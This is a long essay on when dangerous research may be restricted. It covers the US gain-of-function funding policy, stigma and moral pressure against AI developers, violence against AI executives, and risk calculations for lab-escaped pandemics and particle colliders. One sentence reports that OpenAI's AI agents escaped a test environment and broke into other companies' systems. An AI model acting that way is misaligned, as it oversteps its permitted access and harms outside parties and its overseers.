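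The government argues that some research is too dangerous for taxpayers to support at all. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Bhattacharya (2026) announced the ban and wrote that work with biological agents can carry inherent risk even with strong safeguards. ASPR, a federal preparedness agency, answers some of the critics in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, saying that the policy isn't meant to stop anyone from doing or publishing basic or applied research, that it permits the development of essential medical products, and that a new body will review proposals impartially.

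Segal's alternative, better training, would make an accidental leak less likely. But it would do nothing to stop a terrorist from following a published method, which was the main worry about the ferret papers.

ASM's point about breadth is harder to dismiss. Drug developers commonly produce resistance on purpose, by growing a virus in the presence of a new antiviral to see which mutations defeat the drug. The policy forbids this only if the resistant virus could have serious consequences for society, and a footnote tells officials to weigh those consequences against the contribution to new medicines. The assurance about medical products therefore depends on how officials weigh the two. *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a RAND working paper, recommends that agencies adopt objective and transparent criteria for this kind of decision. Such criteria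 would at least let researchers predict what officials will decide.

Brenna Doran, an infection-control consultant, said that existing safeguards already supported safe science, and asked what gap another committee would fill. Earlier rules did leave a gap, because they relied on lists of pathogens. Evans and colleagues point out that avian influenza was on the agriculture department's list but not the health department's. The biosecurity board had recognised in 2010 that it would be better to look at what a genetic sequence does than at the name of the organism. The new policy follows that advice by covering any biological agent, so some of the breadth that ASM complains about is deliberate and useful. Doran also asked who would choose the committee's members, and the government's answer to that is much less satisfying.

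### How the policy compares with the safeguards

Funding agencies will set up the review body, and its members will include government officials. It can only make recommendations, and the president's office has the final say over how every agency implements the policy. This falls well short of the separation of powers that Evans and colleagues describe. The body does improve on the old biosecurity board in three ways. Members must confirm they have no conflicts of interest, they must report publicly every year, and agencies can't fund potentially dangerous research until the body has reviewed it. But nothing in the policy would stop an administration from dismissing members whose advice it disliked. As Reason points out, creating a regulator outside the department that pays for the research would require an act of Congress.

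The incentives also favor exaggerating danger. An official who approves an experiment that goes wrong will face blame, and a scientist who wrongly declares her work safe may lose five years of funding. Neither is likely to suffer for overstating a risk. Audits could correct this, but the body will audit an answer only if the scientist declares the project harmless.

Strict scrutiny gives a more mixed result. Preventing a pandemic is as compelling an interest as a government could have, and refusing to pay for research is milder than outlawing it. Exempting computational work avoids restricting research that can't itself infect anyone. But the ban on funding work in countries of concern is not narrowly tailored to preventing pandemics, since it would apply even to a study of wildflowers. The danger of the research doesn't justify a rule that broad, though there may be other reasons for it,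 such as protecting American technology.

The government could probably also have found a less restrictive means. It has ruled out federal funding for the prohibited experiments everywhere, even in the single high-security facility that Evans and colleagues suggested. A defender could reply that confining the experiments to one facility can't stop people elsewhere from using a published method, so confinement makes sense only if the methods are kept secret, and secrecy has its own drawbacks.

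The policy's central reasons pass Scanlon's test, because nobody could reasonably object to a government trying to prevent a pandemic. The U.S. government also counts economic damage as a reason, including asset losses and trade restrictions in agriculture. People can reasonably want protection from a plant disease that ruins farmers. But Evans and colleagues defended coercive control for catastrophic risks, and their argument doesn't support stopping research on the grounds that it might temporarily reduce exports.

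The policy is more cautious about restricting publication. Journals may give manuscripts extra scrutiny, but the policy doesn't require them to reject any. Agencies can still make limits on sharing information a condition of a grant. Evans and colleagues would want a stricter test for such limits than for a simple refusal of funds, but the policy doesn't set one.

### Research without federal money

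Universities that receive federal life sciences funding will have to report privately funded gain-of-function research to the government each year. The policy strongly encourages them to prevent the dangerous kind, but stopping all such research in the United States would, according to the policy, take new legislation. An interagency group will consider what legislation to propose. Companies and institutes that receive no federal money can ignore the new review system, although this may hurt their chances if they later apply for federal funds. They must still follow the older laws on listed pathogens and exports. A wealthy donor could therefore pay to repeat the ferret experiments with a new influenza strain without asking the new review body.

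## The case for moral pressure outside the law

A donor who wanted to repeat the ferret experiments would still need virologists to do them and a laboratory to host them. The virologists and the people who run the laboratory can refuse without waiting for Congress to act. Defenders of moral pressure think people should use this freedom when a line of research could cause a catastrophe and the law is slow. They can condemn the research in public, decline to work with the people who do it, and stop admiring them for it.

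Nobody owes a scientist collaboration or esteem, and Mill allowed open condemnation of conduct that injures others. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, adds that AI researchers have no moral right to endanger the world, so people who press them to be more careful aren't violating their rights. She lists "public reproof" among the ways to slow AI, alongside negotiation and payments. But unlike argument, moral pressure can work on people who still think their research is safe. Its defenders therefore have to explain how much pressure is fair and how anyone would notice if it were aimed at the wrong research.

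### Miller's argument from stigma

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in 2023 that moral stigma could slow AI more than regulation could. If the public came to see AI research as evil, he expected talented people to leave for other well-paid technical jobs. Investors and suppliers of chips, office space and legal advice would avoid AI companies for fear of sharing the stigma. Governments would then find it easier to pass laws and agree on treaties, because most people would already support them and would report anyone who broke them.

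Miller's historical comparisons are about that last step. Horror at poison gas in the First World War came before the international bans on chemical weapons, and revulsion at human cloning in the 1990s came before the laws against it. Conversely, American states legalised cannabis as the stigma faded. These cases make it plausible that stigma helps bring about legal bans. They are weaker evidence that it could stop AI, since gas had already injured huge numbers of soldiers and hardly anyone was making money from cloning people. Miller expected lost jobs, sexual uses of AI and AI-assisted violence to provoke the outrage.

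He first offered this only as a forecast but later recommended it. He urged people to denounce those who lead, fund and work for AI companies as evil, to ostracise them, and to welcome back anyone who quit and spoke out. He thinks ordinary people judge individuals rather than abstract risks, and won't believe a warning about extinction from someone who stays friendly with the people causing it.

Miller also concedes that the method has worked against research he values. He says that activists on the left stigmatised behaviour genetics, evolutionary psychology and research on intelligence and sex differences, and that this drove away students, cut off funding and kept the work out of leading journals. (Kitcher, who thought scientists had a duty to avoid some of this research, still opposed public discouragement of it.) Miller would use the same tactics against AI because he thinks they would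 do more good there.

If he is right about those fields, stigma can succeed whether or not the research deserves it, so its success against AI would not be evidence that AI is dangerous. Grace explains that people sometimes enforce a norm because they fear punishment for not enforcing it, so the norm can last even when very few of them accept the original reasons. Courts and legislatures can undo a mistaken law, but nobody has the job of reviewing a stigma. People who use one should at least keep the risk open to debate and say what evidence would make them stop.

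They should also limit the penalties. Miller's forecast included landlords who refuse to rent to AI researchers, police who are reluctant to protect them and schools that turn away their children. A scientist who declines a joint project withdraws only her own help, but a town that won't house a researcher punishes him and his children, who have done nothing wrong. Mill thought that depriving someone of a living for her opinions was as bad as imprisoning her. He would allow harsher treatment of dangerous conduct, but severe punishment normally follows a hearing, and people who are ostracized don't get one.

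### Closed minds and careful companies

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who works on AI safety, thinks hostility toward AI researchers backfires. A researcher accused of hastening the apocalypse will probably tell the critic to go away, and will be more inclined to dismiss the next person who raises the subject, even one with better arguments. Byrnes would treat AI researchers as future allies and try to win them over with patient explanation. He thinks critics can perhaps be more direct with people who already accept that AI could be catastrophic.

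After a discussion of Miller's proposal turned to comparisons with Nazis, someone who works on AI safety at OpenAI said the thread did not make him want to engage with people who held such views, much as Byrnes would predict. Miller answers such complaints by saying that safety advocates have tried friendly persuasion for a decade while the companies have only sped up. Others in the discussion preferred to condemn the work without calling the workers evil, partly because it is hard to make amends for that accusation if it turns out to be false. Their approach is better for critics who still hope to persuade anyone.

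Pressure may also affect the wrong people. Grace reports the blogger Scott Alexander's objection that criticism will mostly discourage the friendliest and most careful AI companies, so the reckless ones will develop the technology first. Miller's account of the stigmatised fields gives this some support, since he says the people who stayed in them were unusually stubborn and thick-skinned.

Grace replies that it isn't always bad for a careful developer to fall behind. In one of her simplified games, two developers each decide whether to build a powerful AI. Building costs 1 unit. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance that everything is destroyed and both lose 10. If the world survives and only one of them has built, that one takes 10 from the other. A developer's expected results are:

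| | Rival builds | Rival holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Build** | −6 | −1 |
| **Hold back** | −10 | 0 |

Each does best by copying the other, so if each is confident that the other will hold back, neither has a reason to race. But this depends on the chance of destruction, *p*. Against a rival who holds back, building yields 9 − 20*p*, which is positive whenever *p* is below 45%. A developer who puts the risk at 10% should therefore build regardless of what the rival does. Grace says the median AI researcher in surveys put the chance of human extinction at 5–10%, so with these payoffs the game supports Alexander's objection. She stresses that the payoffs are invented, and extinction is surely worse than losing ten times the cost of a project.

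Grace answers the objection better with her more detailed model. In one version, unsafe AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and the rival puts no effort into safety, yet the careful developer should still put all its effort into safety and give up any chance of winning. This is because half the benefit of its safety work passes to the rival, and making the likely winner safer is worth more than a chance of winning with an unsafe system. The result holds only if the rival can and will use the work, and if the careful developer moves into safety research. A scientist whom critics have shamed out of the field may do something else instead. Critics who accept Grace's reasoning should ask careful developers to change what they work on, and criticize reckless ones most harshly.

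### An appeal from the employees

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" this kind of development. The signatories did not shame anyone, and Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to slow down yet.

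Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta all signed the appeal. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the list of signatories from the first day, when it had 1,134 entries, 267 of them (almost a quarter) anonymous. The list doesn't include reasons for anonymity, but some signatories may have thought that signing even a polite appeal could hurt them at work.

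Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement, according to the newsletter writer thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Byrnes could take this as a sign that people inside the companies will respond to reasons, but events probably contributed to the endorsements too. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

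A rough count using LinkedIn staff figures suggests that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the first evening, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's. thezvi noted that Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously missing. Alexander's objection would lead us to expect this unevenness, since an appeal to conscience reaches some companies and not others. But the signatories had largely avoided the problem by asking for tools to slow the whole frontier, so a company could agree without falling behind.

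Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that the statement's polite wording played down the danger. He wrote that experts disagree about whether AI has a modest or a very high chance of destroying civilisation, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, someone would close it immediately. He also thought that the phrase "emerging risks" let readers imagine security breaches while some signatories meant extinction. thezvi replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and that a blunter text would have attracted fewer signatures. Both can be right. A vague appeal can show that many people want the same next step, but outsiders can't learn from it how dangerous the signatories think their own work is. Someone who shares Miller's view would also point out that most of them presumably continued that work after signing.

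### Asking allies to stop publishing

People who worry about AI also put pressure on one another. Tamsin Leake asked AI safety researchers to stop publishing their ideas about AI, even those meant to make it safe. Far more people, with far more money, are trying to make AI powerful than to make it safe, and Leake thinks the larger group will usually gain more from any published insight. The request covers interpretability research, which studies what happens inside an AI model. Leake wants researchers to share such work only in private with people they trust, or keep it to themselves if they can't. Leake considers even a small push in the wrong direction wrong, and so makes no exception for work with small effects.

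The main reply is that people think worse in secret, because researchers correct each other's mistakes by talking. A group whose members drop every thought that might help the wrong people will reason more slowly and make more errors, even about subjects that seem unrelated. Some of Leake's critics said that the fear of sharing ideas had already become a fear of having them. They also asked where to draw the line, since the objection to publishing could apply to a music generator or even to Alan Turing's work on computation.

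Other critics doubted the danger. They said the field already has more ideas than anyone can test, so a large company would place little value on an untested suggestion from a safety researcher but would value knowing which ideas work. This suggests a more limited rule, that someone who has shown by experiment that a trick makes training cheaper should think hard before publishing it, while someone who is only speculating need not. Szilard's graphite measurement would call for that caution, because it was a definite result with an obvious use.

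The limited rule seems better than Leake's. If thousands of people are working on AI capabilities, they will probably find most ideas soon anyway, so silence would delay them only a little, while the much smaller group working on safety could lose a lot. But the limited rule still has a problem, because researchers often learn how useful a result is only after others have used it. Leake's critics suggested sharing sensitive results in closed groups, which would let some colleagues check the work before everyone has it.

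### Solar geoengineering

Critics of solar geoengineering have opposed even a flight that would have released nothing. Harvard researchers planned to spray up to about two kilograms of mineral dust from a high-altitude balloon and measure its effects. In 2021 they wanted to test the balloon over northern Sweden first, without any dust. The Saami Council, which represents the indigenous Saami people, objected, as did Swedish environmental groups. Harvard's advisory committee recommended postponing the flight so that the researchers could consult the public. The flight never took place, and in March 2024 Harvard announced that the experiment had ended.

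In January 2022 more than sixty scholars called for an international non-use agreement on solar geoengineering. They wanted governments to refuse to fund its development, ban outdoor experiments, grant no patents, never deploy it and oppose it in international bodies. They argued that nobody could govern it fairly, since it would affect every country, and that hope of a technical solution would weaken efforts to cut emissions. In February 2023 another group of more than sixty scientists defended research, including small field experiments, in a public letter. They said that supporting research did not mean supporting use, and that governments might one day have to decide whether to cool the planet this way and would need to know the effects.

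The 2022 call can't have stopped the Swedish flight, because the researchers had already postponed it. The earlier objectors' demand was fair, since the Saami live in the region and nobody had consulted them. But a balloon carrying no dust was physically harmless, so their real objection was to the line of research, and one university's advisory committee was poorly suited to settle that.

By 2026 governments had not agreed a non-use treaty, although African environment ministers had called for one in 2023. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed about £57 million in 2025 to a programme that includes small outdoor experiments, and Florida made geoengineering a crime the same year. Stardust, a private company, raised $60 million in 2025 to develop its own technology. Moral pressure had helped to delay an open university project with an outside committee, and a company that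 answers to investors had since entered the field. Nobody has shown that the delay led to the company's entry, but this is the outcome Alexander feared for AI.

### Harassment and violence

In August 2011 a parcel bomb injured two academics at a campus of the Monterrey Institute of Technology, near Mexico City. A group called Individuals Tending Towards the Wild claimed responsibility. The group opposed nanotechnology, partly because it feared self-replicating machines would consume life on Earth. It sent other bombs to Mexican universities that year.

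On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set a gate on fire. Nobody was hurt. Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man with attempted murder, attempted arson and other crimes. According to court documents described by Fortune (2026), he had written about "our impending extinction". Police say they also found a document listing AI executives and investors. His lawyer and parents said he was in a mental health crisis, and the lawyer called the incident a property crime at most (The News, *Sam Altman recent attack raises fresh concerns about dark turn*). *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that he pleaded not guilty, and describes several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. In July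 a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing, so no court had yet decided what he did or why (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

Two days after the fire, someone reportedly fired a gun from a car outside the same house. Police arrested two people, but IBTimes UK's *Suspect Who Threw Molotov at Sam Altman's Mansion Motivated By Anti-AI Stance* (2026) notes that nobody had confirmed a connection with the first attack.

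Someone who sincerely believes that a project will kill everyone may think that one life weighs little against billions. The Mexican bombers could have reasoned this way, and the catastrophe they feared has not happened. A rule that allowed violence based on sincere belief would have allowed theirs. The people most likely to be wrong would also use it. If ten thousand people share a fear and each has a one in a thousand chance of wrongly deciding that violence is justified, about ten will do so.

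The usual justification for killing in defence of others requires an imminent threat, no milder way to stop it and a good chance that the violence will succeed. An attack on an executive fails these tests. OpenAI has thousands of other employees and several competitors, and opponents of AI can still publish, protest and vote. An attack may even help the companies by discrediting their critics, and Miller himself thinks violence almost always harms a cause. The tests might permit force against a man about to open a vial of smallpox in a crowd, but anyone present could recognise that emergency, and it doesn't justify violence by a campaigner who relies on a disputed forecast. Threats and harassment at home are also wrong, because they frighten people into stopping without giving them or the public any argument to assess.

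After the fire, some people blamed the warnings. The researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt told The Straits Times, for *Anxiety, resentment around AI spur violence against tech's figureheads*, that talk of extinction radicalises vulnerable people, and the policy analyst Dean Ball said the language of those who want to pause or stop AI was "out of control". Ball later joined OpenAI and signed *Pacing the Frontier*, so he evidently doesn't object to every warning. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, also argued that irresponsible criticism has consequences. A colleague named Wolfe answered that it was bad for public debate to lump all critics together as "doomers" and suggest they shouldn't express their concerns.

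Mill thought newspapers should be free to print that corn dealers starve the poor, but that a speaker could be punished for saying so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. Critics of AI may likewise publish their belief that a company is risking human extinction, but they should not post an executive's address, celebrate an attack or hint that someone should carry one out. Douglas's standard for scientists also applies to these critics, so they have a duty not to be reckless once they can foresee that some listeners are desperate. That duty requires them to state how uncertain the danger is. It is also a reason not to call people traitors to humanity, since a frightened listener may conclude that traitors deserve whatever happens to them.

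Groups that bring frightened people together have extra responsibilities. The suspect in the attack on Sam Altman had posted in online forums run by two campaign groups, PauseAI and Stop AI. When he asked Stop AI whether he could talk about violence, the moderators said it would get him banned, and he never came back. PauseAI's moderators had warned him about an ambiguous message, according to The Decoder (2026). Both groups condemned the attack, and *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* (Duffy, 2026) quotes PauseAI's chief executive calling it "the opposite of everything we stand for". The groups seem to have done roughly what they should, although a ban may send a troubled person somewhere with no moderators. PauseAI argues that people with no peaceful outlet are more likely to act alone. This is plausible, though PauseAI has an interest in saying so because it offers such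 an outlet.

Developers share this duty. Combs (2026) reports in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* that talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can create a sense of desperation. An executive who tells people that AI will overturn their lives and that nothing can stop it should expect some of them to despair. Critics still need not give up an honest warning just because a violent person might hear it, since that rule would let anyone willing to use violence silence the people who agree with him.

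## How strong must a claim of catastrophic risk be?

The amount of evidence a warning needs depends on what its author wants people to do about it. A biologist who publishes a risk estimate invites others to look for mistakes, and if they find one, they have usually lost little more than time. But a minister who closes laboratories because of the same estimate harms even the people who found the mistake. A critic can therefore reasonably publish once she has a plausible account of how the catastrophe would happen and has looked hard for flaws in it, while anyone who wants to use force needs stronger evidence than that.

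Let *p* be the probability that a line of research causes a catastrophe, *L* the number of lives it would take, and *C* the harm done by restricting the research, also measured in lives. If we compare only the expected harms, a restriction is worthwhile when *pL* > *C*. To include a presumption in favour of liberty, we can multiply *C* by a factor *k* that is larger for more forceful restrictions. A restriction is then worthwhile when *p* > *kC*/*L*.

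Suppose that stopping some experiments would delay medicines and so cause 100 deaths, and that the catastrophe would kill ten million people. A scientist deciding about her own work might set *k* at 1 and stop if the risk were above one in 100,000. A legislator considering prison sentences might set *k* at 10 and require a risk above one in 10,000. If the catastrophe would kill a billion people, the legislator's threshold would fall to one in a million.

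Irreversible harm is a reason to act sooner, because officials can lift a mistaken pause but can't undo an outbreak. It is a weaker reason for a long ban, which may also do permanent harm if research teams break up and patients die waiting.

Used alone, the test would let people justify almost any ban by imagining a big enough disaster, because it specifies how probable a catastrophe must be but not how good the evidence for that probability must be. A figure of one in a million may be well supported, as it is for a lottery, or invented. The more force a person wants to use, the better the evidence for *p* should be, and the more important it is that someone independent has checked it.

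### Deaths per laboratory-year

The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby produced an estimate that anyone can check line by line. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the American funding pause of that year and asked for an impartial risk assessment before it ended. To show that such an assessment was possible, they multiplied the following figures for work on a deadly influenza virus that spreads easily:

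- American laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level, had 4 recorded infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory-year.
- Simple models gave a 5% to 60% chance that one infected worker would start a global outbreak. The chance of a pandemic is then between 0.01% and roughly 0.1% per laboratory-year.
- Past influenza pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, which was then about seven billion.
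- The virus might kill anywhere from 1% of those infected to 60%, close to the recorded death rate for H5N1 bird flu.

A pandemic would therefore kill between 17 million and 1.6 billion people. Lipsitch and Inglesby round the lower figure to 20 million, which gives an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.6 million deaths per laboratory-year. Their article originally gave a range of 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths. The lower figure was inconsistent with their printed minimum expected toll of 2,000, since 0.01% of 2 million is 200. They corrected the figures two months later in an *Erratum* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2015).

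Another estimate uses records from a federal institute whose staff had three infections in 634,500 hours of work, an infection rate of about 1% per full-time worker per year. The same multiplication gives roughly 8,000 to 10 million expected deaths per worker-year.

An expected toll is an average, not a forecast. By these figures, a laboratory has a better than 99.8% chance of not starting a pandemic in a given year. The range is also very wide, mainly because nobody knows how deadly a new strain would be.

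Lipsitch and Inglesby gave reasons why their estimate of the risk could be too high or too low. The risk could be lower because most such laboratories take extra precautions and because a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. It could be higher because other countries may have weaker standards, and because the count of 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other safety levels while the count of four infections excluded them. Merler, Ajelli and colleagues (2013), in *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, note that American laboratories reported 11 infections at all safety levels from 2004 to 2010, and that none of the infected people died or infected anyone else. This is only mildly reassuring about influenza, since none of the infections involved a virus.

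### Fouchier's estimate

Ron Fouchier, who led one of the two teams behind the ferret experiments, started from the same American records and reached a very different answer. Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, calculated that a worker in his laboratory would catch the virus and pass it on less than once in 33 billion years. That makes the annual risk about 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. These are the assumptions that make up the gap, with the replies from their *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015):

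| Fouchier's assumption | Lowers the risk by a factor of | Lipsitch and Inglesby's reply |
|---|---|---|
| American records show no viral infections, and only ten people can enter his laboratory | 14 | A record without infections doesn't rule out a substantial rate |
| Airtight cabinets, training and work in pairs prevent infections | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccination protects workers | 3 | The recorded infection rate already reflects vaccination for many pathogens |
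| Workers take an antiviral drug after any exposure | 5 | The drug may not work against a new strain |
| Vaccinated and treated workers shed less virus | 100 | 5 to 8 is more likely |
| Exposed workers go into quarantine | 100 | No data support the number, and someone has to notice the exposure |
| A virus adapted to ferrets spreads less well among people | 2 | Nobody can know this before doing the experiment |

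The factor of 14 comes partly from a statistical mistake. Fouchier took the rate of viral infections to be below 1 in 2,044 because none had occurred in 2,044 laboratory-years. But if something hasn't happened in *n* trials, its probability could be as high as about 3/*n* at the usual 95% confidence level. Here that is 0.15%, not far below Lipsitch and Inglesby's 0.2%. Viruses had also escaped elsewhere. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* lists SARS outbreaks associated with laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004.

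A more serious problem is that Fouchier multiplied the effects of his safeguards as if they would fail independently. The drug and the quarantine both depend on someone noticing the exposure. If one exposure in a hundred goes unnoticed, the two together can reduce the risk at most a hundredfold, however well each works. Fouchier calculates a five hundredfold reduction from them, before counting the lower shedding. The worry is realistic, since Lipsitch and Inglesby point to three accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which staff sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory, wrongly thinking it was harmless. Fouchier's cabinets would not protect people who received such material.

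Fouchier was right that a good laboratory may be much safer than average, and right to object to using 60% as the death rate, since doctors may have missed mild cases. But he had earlier called the virus he made "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", and his new doubts about whether ferret results apply to people weaken the case for the experiments as well as the estimate of their risk. If only a quarter of the strains that spread between ferrets would be dangerous to people, the risk would fall to a quarter of the original estimate, which is still high if the estimate was roughly right. But health officials who used the results to look for threatening viruses in nature would be looking for the wrong ones three times out of four.

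Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, accepted Fouchier's infection rate of one in a million per laboratory-year, but not his reductions to the risk that an infection would then spread. At that rate, 30 laboratories working for ten years would have about a 0.03% chance of at least one infection. If an infection had a 10% chance of causing a pandemic that killed 140 million people, the expected toll would be 4,200 deaths, or 14 per laboratory per year. Klotz argued that no ethics board would approve a study expected to kill 14 people a year.

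A later and much more detailed assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific put the chance of an accidental pandemic from all such research in the United States at 0.002% to 0.1% a year, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. For the 15 laboratories that Klotz counted under the funding pause, Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures imply a chance of 0.15% to 1.5% a year, 15 to 75 times higher than Gryphon's range. Fouchier's figures imply less than one in a billion, tens of thousands of times lower than Gryphon's range. Lipsitch and Inglesby probably overestimated the risk, but they came far closer than Fouchier did.

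Lipsitch and Inglesby's risk estimate was good enough to publish and to support their request for a temporary halt to funding while impartial people did the calculation properly. It would not have justified a permanent ban with criminal penalties, which would also require comparing the benefits of Fouchier's experiments with those of other research. The experiments may have unforeseen benefits, but as Lipsitch and Inglesby point out, so may other research funded with the same money.

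### The chance that the argument is wrong

Fouchier's 33 billion years is the answer only if his reasoning contains no serious mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how much this qualification matters when experts report very small risks. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the claim that the expert's argument is sound. The expert reports P(*X*|*A*), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. What everyone else needs is P(*X*):

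P(*X*) = P(*X*|*A*)P(*A*) + P(*X*|not *A*)P(not *A*)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so we give it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and we think the chance of catastrophe would be only one in a thousand even then. The case where the argument is sound adds about one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the reported figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

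A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Excellent scientists also make mistakes when the stakes are high. In 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8 because its designers had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

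If there is a 1% chance that Fouchier's argument is flawed, and the risk in that case is 0.01% per laboratory-year, the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, the formula gives an overall risk of about one in a million per laboratory-year. That is more than 30,000 times Fouchier's estimate. If a pandemic killed 20 million people, the expected toll would be 20 deaths a year for each laboratory.

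Ord and colleagues applied the formula mainly to particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York, some people feared that it might create "strangelets", hypothetical particles that could convert the Earth into a different kind of matter. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in space without destroying the stars, and one analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year. That analysis took about 30 steps, and if each had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%.

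The argument did have a gap. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody can observe the destruction of their own planet, so observers would find that their planet had survived even if such disasters were common. After correcting for this, they still put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year. But by the time they published, the collider had been running for five years on a flawed safety argument, and ridiculing its critics would not have exposed the flaw.

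The possibility of an error in the safety argument doesn't show that the collider was dangerous, because most such errors leave the world as safe as it was. With a 0.3% chance of error, the second term in the formula is larger than two in a billion only if the chance of disaster, given an error, is above about one in 1.5 million. The weakest part of the method is that nobody has a good way to estimate that chance.

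The difficulty is greater for the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, which people mainly feared would create dangerous black holes. Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and that the safety case has only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the chance of disaster if it is flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They think it too bold to assume this without further argument. They seem too pessimistic, since black holes would have to form, survive and grow quickly inside the Earth, and a flaw in the safety case is not evidence that any of this would happen.

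A better way to reduce the risk of error is to have several independent arguments. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of failing, and their failures are independent, both will fail only one time in a million. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano took a similar approach for the Geneva collider. They argued that tiny black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would probably keep an electric charge and so behave differently from the dangerous kind, and that if both claims were wrong, dense stars would already have been destroyed. Such a set of arguments is much more convincing than a very small probability. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano also spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but no human argument is reliable enough to support that figure.

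A critic has to describe a plausible mechanism for catastrophe before she can demand that scientists consider their own fallibility. Without this requirement, her reasoning might seem to forbid everything, since nobody can be quite certain that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues argue that when there is no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel out.

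A critic also has to consider the chance that her own argument is flawed. Accounting for that chance lowers extremely high estimates of risk, just as it raises extremely low ones. Suppose her argument implies a 99% chance that a technology will kill everyone. If there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk in that case is 10%, the overall risk is about 81%, which is still terrifying but no longer nearly certain.

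### Precaution in both directions

Some critics prefer the precautionary principle because it doesn't require an estimate. In its strong form, the principle forbids any activity that might cause a catastrophe until someone shows that it is safe. The philosopher Steve Clarke objects that the strong form is paradoxical. A ban on influenza experiments might also cause a catastrophe, if a natural pandemic killed millions of people whom the research would have saved, and nobody can prove it won't. The principle then forbids both the experiments and the ban. Weaker versions, such as the rule that uncertainty is no excuse for ignoring a danger, avoid the paradox but don't require anyone to stop.

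Stephen Gardiner gave the best reply in 2006, when he recast the principle as a form of "maximin", the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He limited it to cases where we have no reliable probabilities, would gain little by gambling, and could not accept the worst outcome. Clarke (2009), in *New technologies, common sense and the paradoxical precautionary principle*, grants that this removes the paradox but says the restricted principle covers far fewer cases than advocates of strong precaution want.

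Clarke is right about that, and the advocates should accept the narrower principle. The principle fits mirror bacteria well because nobody can give a reliable probability of catastrophe, the worst result of making them is much worse than that of not making them, and WHO expects few benefits that chemistry could not provide. It doesn't fit influenza experiments, because a pandemic is the worst outcome whether or not they go ahead.

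For influenza, we have to compare probabilities to judge whether the experiments prevent more deaths than they cause. Fouchier notes that natural influenza pandemics have come about every 30 years, which is an annual chance of about 3.3%. He concludes, surely correctly, that the next one is far more likely to start in nature than in a laboratory. If the research adds 0.15 percentage points to the annual chance, the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range for 15 laboratories, it has to reduce deaths from natural pandemics by about 4.5% to prevent as many deaths as it causes, assuming that both kinds of pandemic are equally deadly. At Gryphon's lowest figure, a reduction of 0.06% would be enough. People who disagree about the experiments could usefully argue about which reduction is realistic.

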